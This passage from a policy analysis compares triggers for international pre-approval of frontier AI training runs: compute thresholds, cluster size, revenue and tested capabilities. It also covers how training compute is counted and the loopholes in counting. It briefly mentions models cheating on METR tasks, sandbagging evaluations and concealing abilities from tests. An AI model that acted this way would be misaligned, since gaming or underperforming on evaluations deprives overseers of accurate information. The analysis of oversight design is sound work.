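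Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster of chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, *A Narrow Path* would regulate clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, and ban those above 10¹⁹, or about 10,000. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. The largest legal cluster in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years at full speed to reach the banned total of 10²⁷ FLOP, while Aguirre's would need about four months. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* therefore constrains training more than its limit on total compute does. It is also harder to win support for, because data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents already existed in 2025.

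These compute thresholds don't capture post-training well. *A Narrow Path* requires a separate licence for any change that increases an existing model's capabilities, regardless of the FLOP used. This closes the loophole of improving a model after training with little compute, but someone has to decide in advance whether a change will make the model more capable.

### The political position in late 2026

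None of the measures that governments and companies had announced by early October 2026 gave an international body the power to refuse a training run.

The United States came closest to pre-approval with a voluntary system for releases. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of 2 June that told the security agencies to build a secret test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, give the government up to thirty days' access and help choose which partners get the model early. Within weeks the government had used this arrangement to influence the release terms of two of the most powerful models. But the arrangement applies to finished models, and rival governments can't check the result of a secret test.

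In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development. He had offered to admit embedded evaluators to his own company, and he also asked developers to coordinate and countries to cooperate. An evaluator with an employee's access might see a dangerous run coming, but that access would not give them the power to stop it.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, so if an auditor reported that a company had ignored its own safeguards, the company could still train the model.

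The United States and China, whose inspectors would hold the vetoes proposed in MIRI's paper, had agreed a few days earlier to talk. Axios reported that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

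## Which measurable fact should set off the duty to seek approval?

Laws and proposals have used five kinds of fact to identify AI work that deserves attention. A pre-approval trigger needs a fact that the developer knows from its own plans and an outsider can check.

| | Who can check it | Known before the run? | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total training compute** | Inspectors with the plans, the chip inventory and the logs | Yes, as a plan | Very large models with narrow, harmless uses | Smaller models that cheap post-training or long thinking time makes capable |
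| **Capacity of the chip cluster** | Inspectors, and foreign intelligence services if the site is big | Yes, often months ahead | Data centres that only run finished models | Long runs on small clusters and runs split between sites |
| **Developer's revenue or spending** | Auditors and tax authorities | Yes, for the previous year | Harmless runs by rich companies | Dangerous runs by start-ups and government laboratories |
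| **Tested capabilities** | Evaluators with access to the model | Only if the developer is training an existing model further | Models that score well but do little harm | Abilities that the tests don't cover or the model conceals |
| **Training technique** | Engineers with access to the code | Mostly | Routine uses of a listed technique | Techniques that nobody has listed |

Planned training compute is the best trigger of the five, because it describes the run itself and the developer knows it before starting. It works better with cluster capacity as a backstop. The other three are more useful for deciding how demanding a developer's duties should be, or for catching cases that the compute figure misses.

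### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model that poses "systemic risk". The basic test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would struggle to apply that test to every new model, so the Act adds a number. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out how the pieces fit together:

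- Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.
- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that the model will cross it.
- The provider may then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.
- The Commission may designate a model below the line because of its capabilities or impact.

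The compute threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case, and the rest is left to judgment. If a model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider has to persuade the Commission that it is harmless, whereas if it used 8 × 10²⁴, the Commission has to find a reason to designate it. This designation power resembles the power to call in small mergers that the Commission claimed in the Illumina case, except that legislators wrote the designation power into the law.

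The Act doesn't require any provider, even one above the threshold, to get approval before a training run. Providers above the threshold must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Copying the right of rebuttal into a pre-approval treaty would achieve little. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider can hardly show that a model is harmless before the model exists, although it could compare the design with existing models. A safety case would contain the same comparison, so the developer and the Agency would argue over it twice, first to decide whether the run needed review and again during the review.

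Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The Act defines a general-purpose model so loosely that one could argue about whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, qualifies. Officials with limited time will probably look first at models that have crossed the threshold.

The threshold could still cover many models. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would have crossed it by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. An approval body might read 25 safety cases properly, but not 2,000. Erben and colleagues would prefer a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models.

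### When the developer knows the total

A developer learns the size of its training run gradually. According to Erben and colleagues, it plans the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training. At that point it knows the most compute it could use but is very unsure how much it will use. It settles the model's design 1 to 3 months ahead and tests the design on smaller models 2 to 6 weeks ahead. It commits the chips between a few days and two weeks before the start, and only then has a figure it can be confident about. These timings are rough and partly based on informal conversations with people at AI companies.

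Two weeks is enough time for a notification but not for a 60-day review. If Tarn, the imaginary developer, waited for a confident figure before applying, its chips could stand idle for more than six weeks. Tarn would do better to apply two or three months ahead for a ceiling, such as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and then stay below it. The trigger should refer to the most compute the developer asks to use, because the exact total isn't settled when it needs to apply.

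### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California and New York use a higher compute threshold than the EU and add a revenue test. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

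New York uses the two tests to set two levels of duty. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that any frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also register with the state, publish a safety framework and regularly summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November.

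New York's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Tarn's planned total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶. The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold, so Tarn would become a frontier developer at the start of the run. If Tarn and its affiliates had revenue of $300 million last year, Tarn would have to file the basic report and the incident notices. If they had $600 million, it would have the heavier duties as well. Either way, it could train without New York's permission.

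The same is true in the other two states. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

These laws show that legislators can agree on a numerical threshold and that companies can work with one. They are weaker evidence about where a treaty should set its threshold, because mistakes matter more under pre-approval. A company covered by mistake under a reporting law has to write an unnecessary report, but under pre-approval the same mistake could leave thousands of chips idle while the company waits for a decision.

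Both states also limit the law to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This would probably exempt a giant weather model, but "broad" and "general" are matters of degree. No one would have to interpret them if a treaty required approval for every run above the threshold and gave weather models a quick review.

### What spending adds

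New York first tried a different test. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. When she signed it, Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's tests.

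A minimum cost would keep the law from reaching small companies as computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would also exempt some runs above the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, which would make a run of 10²⁶ cost about $70 million. New York's original definition, with its $100 million minimum, would not have covered that run. They also report that a dollar buys about 35% more compute each year. After three years at that rate, $100 million would buy about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could go well past the compute threshold without meeting the cost condition.

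People can also disagree about what a run cost. The total might include failed experiments and researchers' salaries, and a company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to charge to each run. An auditor could apply a detailed accounting rule, but writing one would take as much work as writing a rule for counting operations.

Revenue is easier to audit, but it is less closely tied to the training run. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a huge model without meeting New York's $500 million revenue test, and a government laboratory may have no revenue at all. These gaps are tolerable for a state that wants to spare small businesses paperwork, but a treaty that exempted government laboratories would be worthless to rival governments.

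### Gains that training compute misses

Critics of compute thresholds argue that developers now improve models in ways that a count of training operations measures poorly. When Caputo wrote in January 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. One explanation was a shortage of text. Leading models had trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) out of perhaps 300 trillion in the world, and much of the rest may be of poor quality. Caputo acknowledges that people disagreed about whether pre-training was reaching a limit.

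*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. That month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

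The objection covers post-training and inference, which need different answers. Post-training is still training, so a treaty can count it, as the EU and New York do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used roughly 20 per cent of its compute for post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. A trigger that counted only pre-training would have understated that run's compute by about a fifth, but a treaty can fix this by changing the counting rule while keeping compute as the measure.

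Counting post-training compute wouldn't help if a small amount of it produced a large gain. Suppose Tarn trains its model with consent and later spends another 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, which adds less than 1 per cent to the total but makes the model far better at breaking into computers. If the trigger applies to the model's running total, this update needs consent, but so does every trivial one. If it applies only to large additions, Tarn may proceed without consent. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds would stop working altogether if companies kept their old models and improved them mainly by such low-compute methods, but they saw no sign of that in 2025.

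Inference is the use of a finished model, and a model often gives better answers when it uses more compute on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher's claim that reasoning during inference is worth a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The researcher is not a neutral source for that figure, but the basic effect is real. A count of training operations cannot include the compute that people will later use to run the model. Erben and colleagues therefore exclude later users' inference from the threshold, but they include inference that a developer uses as part of training.

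A pre-approval regime should consider inference mainly during the review. Reviewers should assume that people will eventually run the model with much more compute than the developer used in its tests. Drafters could also set the threshold lower to leave a margin for this. Neither measure helps with an existing model, because its owner can run it for longer without training anything. Only a rule about use could deal with that.

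The critics have shown that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and it may well become a worse one. But a filter doesn't have to be perfect, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better proxy among the properties of models.

### The size of the cluster

A treaty could instead require consent before anyone trains on a large enough group of chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP would take about 7.3 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

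*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses this arithmetic to set the largest cluster that may go unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own more. Someone who secretly used them at full speed could reach the paper's approval threshold in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the threshold for its ban. At 40 per cent of full speed, the two thresholds would take 18 days and five years. The paper also gets 7.3 days, but it assumes half speed and 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

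The results are considerably different for larger clusters. The times below again assume full speed, and the last column uses the paper's estimates of which clusters governments could find.

| H100s | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | With great difficulty |
| **1,000** | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
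| **10,000** | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably |
| **100,000** | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Yes |

The clusters that are hard to find are also too slow for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rival government that can locate sites with 10,000 chips could be somewhat confident that it knows where such runs might take place. It could not have that confidence about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish one in less than two weeks.

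The cluster threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was too high to catch every training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, separately, to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The cluster threshold equals about 101,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would have fallen below this threshold but could still have finished the run in four months. Large runs typically last two to six months, so a cluster threshold meant to catch every run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to start at about 6,500 H100s.

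A trigger set at that level would also cover much besides frontier training runs. A developer can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, and a developer with 10,000 chips may use them for many small experiments. Requiring consent for everything run on a large cluster would overwhelm the Agency.

Developers could also split a run between sites. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or work together on a job. Inspectors can measure the link, but they can't tell from one building whether its chips are working with chips in another country. The draft also limits the combined memory of an unmonitored cluster, which makes splitting a run harder.

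### What the model can do

A capability trigger can't cover a model that doesn't exist yet, but a treaty could use one to require approval before a developer trains an existing model further.

METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it would be to use measured capability as the trigger. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not treat the figures as robust.

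Suppose a treaty required consent for further training of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. OpenAI could cite METR's estimate of 11.3 hours and continue training, while a rival government could cite METR's estimate of 71 hours and accuse it of a violation. Each side would have a reasonable argument, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether a model can do it. METR's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest. By comparison, Erben and colleagues report that the two standard ways of estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of two.

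If the drafters settled the scoring rule in advance, the two sides would get the same number from the same attempts, but they might still dispute the attempts themselves. Test results can change with the wording of the questions, and a model may fail because the evaluators didn't know how to get its best performance. Developers can also train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

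Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger would give developers a reason to test less for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would mean waiting for the Agency's consent. They would still consider special duties for a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, if lawmakers drafted the trigger cautiously.

A treaty could use test results to require approval for more training runs, but not to exempt any. If a model completed a realistic attack on a power station's computers under agreed conditions, further training would need approval even below the compute threshold. Runs above the threshold would need approval whatever the test result. This would reduce the incentive to sandbag (deliberately score badly), because developers of those larger runs would gain nothing from it.

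### How the developer trains it

New York's original law had a second test for models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one or its output. The law covered such a model if the compute cost more than $5 million and the large model was a frontier model. This was a sensible attempt to catch models that are more capable than their training compute suggests.

But the definition also required the small model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Before the run, an engineer with the code could confirm that a developer planned to use distillation, but nobody could confirm that the result would be similar to the original, and people might disagree about that even afterwards. The final law defines a frontier model by its type and its training compute, with no separate way for a distilled model to qualify.

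A trigger that named a training technique, without testing the result, would be easier to check but would cover too many runs. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, but practically every frontier developer now uses it, so a trigger based on the name alone would cover a vast number of harmless experiments. A minimum size would fix that by making the trigger depend on compute again.

A list of techniques would also go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that future dangers may depend on particular forms of reinforcement learning that lawmakers can't identify in advance. MIRI's list of approved methods avoids this problem but would cause disputes over small changes to those methods.

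### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly regulate companies instead of models. They compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Regulators approve medicines one by one, but what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory seldom makes it riskier.

Several dangers come from the company as a whole more than from any one model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or a disloyal employee might disable a safety system. A highly capable model that lacks knowledge of pathogens could work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, even though each used little training compute. A regulator who looked only at models above a threshold would miss much of this.

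Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Large AI companies change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would need to revise that figure less often than a compute threshold. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a spending trigger would miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

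This is a good argument for supervising developers, but it doesn't identify which training runs need consent. A company that spends $1 billion a year may start hundreds of runs. The Agency could review all of them, which would waste most of its time, or only the large ones, which would require a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose pre-approval and leave open how strict the duties should be. They suggest that companies might have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Using that wording as a trigger for consent would be risky, because a developer that misjudged the likely gain would break the treaty.

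The $1 billion figure also requires more judgment than it appears to, because it counts only spending on models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability comparable to a person's. Two auditors could agree on a company's total budget but disagree about which projects had that aim. A foreign inspector would have an even harder job if the developer were a military laboratory with a secret budget.

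Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed version, in which training one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP brings the whole company under supervision. A treaty could likewise require consent for each large run and security inspections of any developer that had ever applied. The inspections would cover theft of methods and disloyal employees, and the developer would still know which runs it had to submit.

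### Compute with a cluster backstop

The main weakness of planned compute is that the developer supplies the plan. The treaty can reduce this weakness by borrowing the EU's idea of a presumption and using cluster capacity to presume the size of a run instead of its danger. The clause might read: "A run requires consent if it will bring a model's total training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Agency shall presume this of any run whose reserved chips could exceed that total at full speed, unless the developer shows otherwise."

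Suppose Heron, another imaginary developer, reserves 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the presumption applies. Heron replies that it will use only 6 × 10²⁵, because chips never reach full speed in practice and some will be serving customers. It can support this with its training schedule and records of how fast the chips ran on earlier jobs. The Agency only has to decide whether the figure is believable, not whether the model would be dangerous. If Heron's evidence is weak, it can apply for consent or reserve 13,000 chips instead, which could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days even at full speed.

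## How is the compute of a planned run counted?

A clause that requires consent above 10²⁶ FLOP of "total training compute" has to define the total. Tarn's run, for example, is over the threshold only if its post-training counts. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which operations to include, since the arithmetic is fairly easy.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines on the AI Act. The first starts from the model's design. For many large language models:

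C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. A token counts toward D each time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

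Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only part of the network. If a model has 700 billion parameters but uses 70 billion for any one token, putting 700 billion into the formula gives ten times the true figure. The formula underestimates the compute for training on very long documents, because comparing each token with all the earlier ones takes extra operations. It also works poorly for reinforcement learning, because a model may generate many answers for each one it learns from.

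The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reach. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly 4.4 million H100-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 chips.

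An outsider is more likely to know the chip-hours than the utilisation. If an inspector has confirmed only the 4.4 million chip-hours, assuming a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent gives a total of 4.7 to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below 10²⁶. But a run with sixteen times as many chip-hours would total between 7.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the inspector couldn't tell whether it had needed consent.

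Using both methods helps to catch mistakes. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This gives a sensible best estimate but works less well for a legal limit. If the limit were 10²⁶, a developer whose hardware-based estimate was 1.1 × 10²⁶ could offer a design-based estimate of 9 × 10²⁵, and the geometric mean would fall just under the limit. A pre-approval rule should therefore use the higher of the two estimates.

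The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could then honestly report 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁶. Such an error does little harm when developers only have to notify. Under pre-approval, the uncertainty should count against the developer, so anyone with that margin of error would have to apply for runs estimated at about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

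### Counting capacity instead of use

Drafters can avoid the utilisation problem by assuming that every chip runs at full speed. An inspector then needs only the number of chips, the dates and the manufacturer's data sheet. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, measured clusters in a similar way, by their "theoretical maximum computing capacity".

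The drawback of a capacity rule is that it also covers runs that perform less computation than the trigger. The 70-billion-parameter model would count as 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times what it used. With a trigger of 10²⁶, any run of more than 28 million H100-hours would need consent, though at 40 per cent utilisation a run of that size performs only 4 × 10²⁵. Drafters could raise the trigger to 2.5 × 10²⁶, but a developer that reached 50 per cent utilisation could then perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ without consent.

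The presumption applied to Heron, the developer that reserved 20,000 chips, is a compromise because inspectors would have to assess utilisation only for developers that claimed to be below the compute threshold.

### Which operations belong in the total

The table compares the Commission's guidance with the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the definitions in MIRI's draft, posted on the If Anyone Builds It website.

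| | Commission's guidance | SB 53 | MIRI's online draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number format** | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations count | The 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher |
| **Failed experiments** | Left out if they helped only by teaching people something | Not mentioned | Large searches that update parameters are training runs |
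| **Synthetic data** | Counts, including discarded data, unless it is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Distillation** | Leaves out the large model's training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Counts, except for training separate scoring models | Counts | Counts, including self-play |
| **Continued training** | Counts if the original developer does it; a separate test covers other firms | Counts, with "other material modifications" | Counts as post-training, which has its own limit |
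| **Merged models** | Adds the training compute of each | Perhaps a "material modification" | Not mentioned |
| **Run exceeds its estimate** | Developer must monitor the total and notify | Covers compute a developer "has used, or intends to use" | Not in the definitions |

The number format matters because chips such as the H100 work twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. If a treaty converted everything to 16-bit equivalents, 8-bit operations might count for half, and developers could nearly double the size of a run by switching to 8-bit. The Commission removes this advantage by counting all operations equally. MIRI's draft also removes it, by taking the higher of two totals, and may count a 32-bit operation as more than one. The draft doesn't give a conversion rate for operations, but it weights chip speed by the number of bits, which suggests that a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit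 ones. An equal count is easier to check because nobody has to infer a conversion rate.

The number format also affects any rule based on peak speed. Heron could avoid the presumption by reserving 13,000 H100s for 90 days, but only if the treaty used their 16-bit speed. At their 8-bit speed, the same chips could perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for calculations that skip zeros, but MIRI's formula for chip performance excludes those speeds. A treaty should list the speed to use for each chip and format.

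Hardware often fails during large runs, and the developer then has to return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat some of the training. The design formula counts the repeated steps once, while the chip records include both attempts. Counting both is simpler because an inspector doesn't have to find out which attempt was kept.

Developers may also discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole prediction step, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. The Commission lets developers leave these extra operations out of the count. An inspector working from chip records would struggle to separate them from the rest, so a checkable rule would include them, even though they don't improve the model.

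Failed experiments are different because their parameters don't end up in the new model. The Commission leaves their compute out of the count. That seems right for pre-approval too, because any experiment above the threshold would need its own consent, and it would be hard to decide which of a company's thousands of small trials had contributed to which model.

### Data that a model writes

Suppose a developer uses the 70-billion-parameter model to generate 15 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth to train a successor of the same size. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the 1.5 trillion tokens it keeps takes 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission would count both, including the compute used to generate the discarded tokens, because the developer had to produce them to find the best ones. SB 53 doesn't mention data generation,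 so the developer could argue that only the training compute counts.

The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This gives a developer a reason to publish its own synthetic data shortly before training. A treaty could limit the exception to data that someone else produced.

Leaving out the compute used to generate data would matter most in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that during training, choosing a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed about 99.8 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games depended on how well the program played at the time and would have been much less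 useful for training another program.

They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This saves paperwork, but it could take Tarn's run below the threshold. Post-training is 18 per cent of Tarn's planned total, and leaving it out would reduce the count to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator could still ask for the figures, but it would first have to suspect a problem. A treaty could instead let Tarn give rough estimates for small items, as long as it included them in the total.

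### Building on earlier models

A developer can make a run appear smaller by starting from an existing model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a drafting rule for each of the main ways to do this.

One proposal would add fine-tuning compute to the total once it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute that trained the original model. The figure comes from a published relationship between compute and a model's average error on new text. That error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so the threshold is based on an improvement of 2 per cent. This takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4 per cent more, which is rounded up to 15. Several small updates would count together, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by fine-tuning in instalments. The rule would also spare regulators from tracking every minor change. By the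 end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

However, average error is a poor guide to particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos cite work in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute drastically improved performance on some tasks. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, their rule would ignore updates of up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP would be stricter and easier to check. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, so using up the allowance would cost about $1 million, which few hobbyists would spend.

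Dividing the training between companies creates another gap. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and a second firm trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, so neither firm qualifies. The Commission's guidance treats the second firm as the model's provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, and 2 × 10²⁵ is about 22 per cent. Under pre-approval, a firm should count all the compute already used to train the model it starts from, so that the second firm needs consent before it takes the total past 10²⁶. It would need to know the first firm's total, which the treaty could require developers to publish with their models.

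Distillation is harder to deal with because the small model doesn't inherit any parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that learning from an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They suggest either covering every small model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models trained this way. The first rule would cover a model that a student trained on a laptop using ChatGPT's answers, and the second would cover a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if its teacher was weak. A treaty could combine the two by requiring consent only if the teacher's training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and the new model's will exceed 10²⁵.

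A tenfold saving is also a generous estimate. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, which would justify a limit of 4 × 10²⁵. They also worry that a company could train a large teacher model, keep it secret and sell only the small one. Pre-approval closes most of that loophole if the rule is enforceable, because the company would have needed consent to train the teacher whether or not it meant to release it.

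Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their parameters. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each takes hardly any compute, but the Commission would add their totals to get 1.2 × 10²⁶. This prevents a developer from lowering its count by training a large model in pieces. Erben and colleagues object that the merged model's abilities don't grow in proportion to the combined compute, and point out that some developers routinely merge parallel branches of the same run. At a minimum, the treaty should count shared training only once. If two branches start from the same model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each adds 10²⁵, merging them should give 7 × 10²⁵, not 1.2 × 10²⁶.

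Another method is to add new, untrained parameters to a small trained model and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, and suggest lowering a 10²⁶ threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁵ when a developer does it. The small model's compute should count towards the total. But a separate discount for every technique would soon make the treaty unworkable, and these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the savings. A general power to call in runs somewhat below the threshold would cover expanded models without agreement on a percentage.

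Their last proposal accounts for compute used at inference. They estimate that a model given a hundred to a thousand times the usual compute for each answer can match one trained with about a hundred times more compute. They would therefore treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as if it had used 10²⁶ when its developer runs it that way. An inspector could not apply this rule before training, because the developer can decide later how much compute the model uses for each answer. The trade-off also varies, and in mathematics and coding it extends to much larger savings in training compute. Inference after training is therefore better left to the review.

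### Runs that exceed their estimate

The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if the model crosses the threshold. Under pre-approval, that notice would come too late. SB 53 covers compute that a developer "intends to use", so it applies to a run early but depends on what the developer's managers intend. A company could intend to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and change its mind when the results looked good.

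A hard ceiling is easier to check. Consent would cover the total compute stated in the application, and a developer without consent would have to stop at 10²⁶. A developer that stops can save the model and resume later, so it loses only time. But thousands of chips may stand idle during a second review, which gives developers a strong reason to request a higher ceiling than they expect to need. This does little harm if reviewers assess the run as if it will use the full amount.

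### A model clause

By January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The following clause is meant to meet both tests, and the words in bold still need judgment.

> 1. Nobody may take a model's total above 10²⁶ FLOP without consent.
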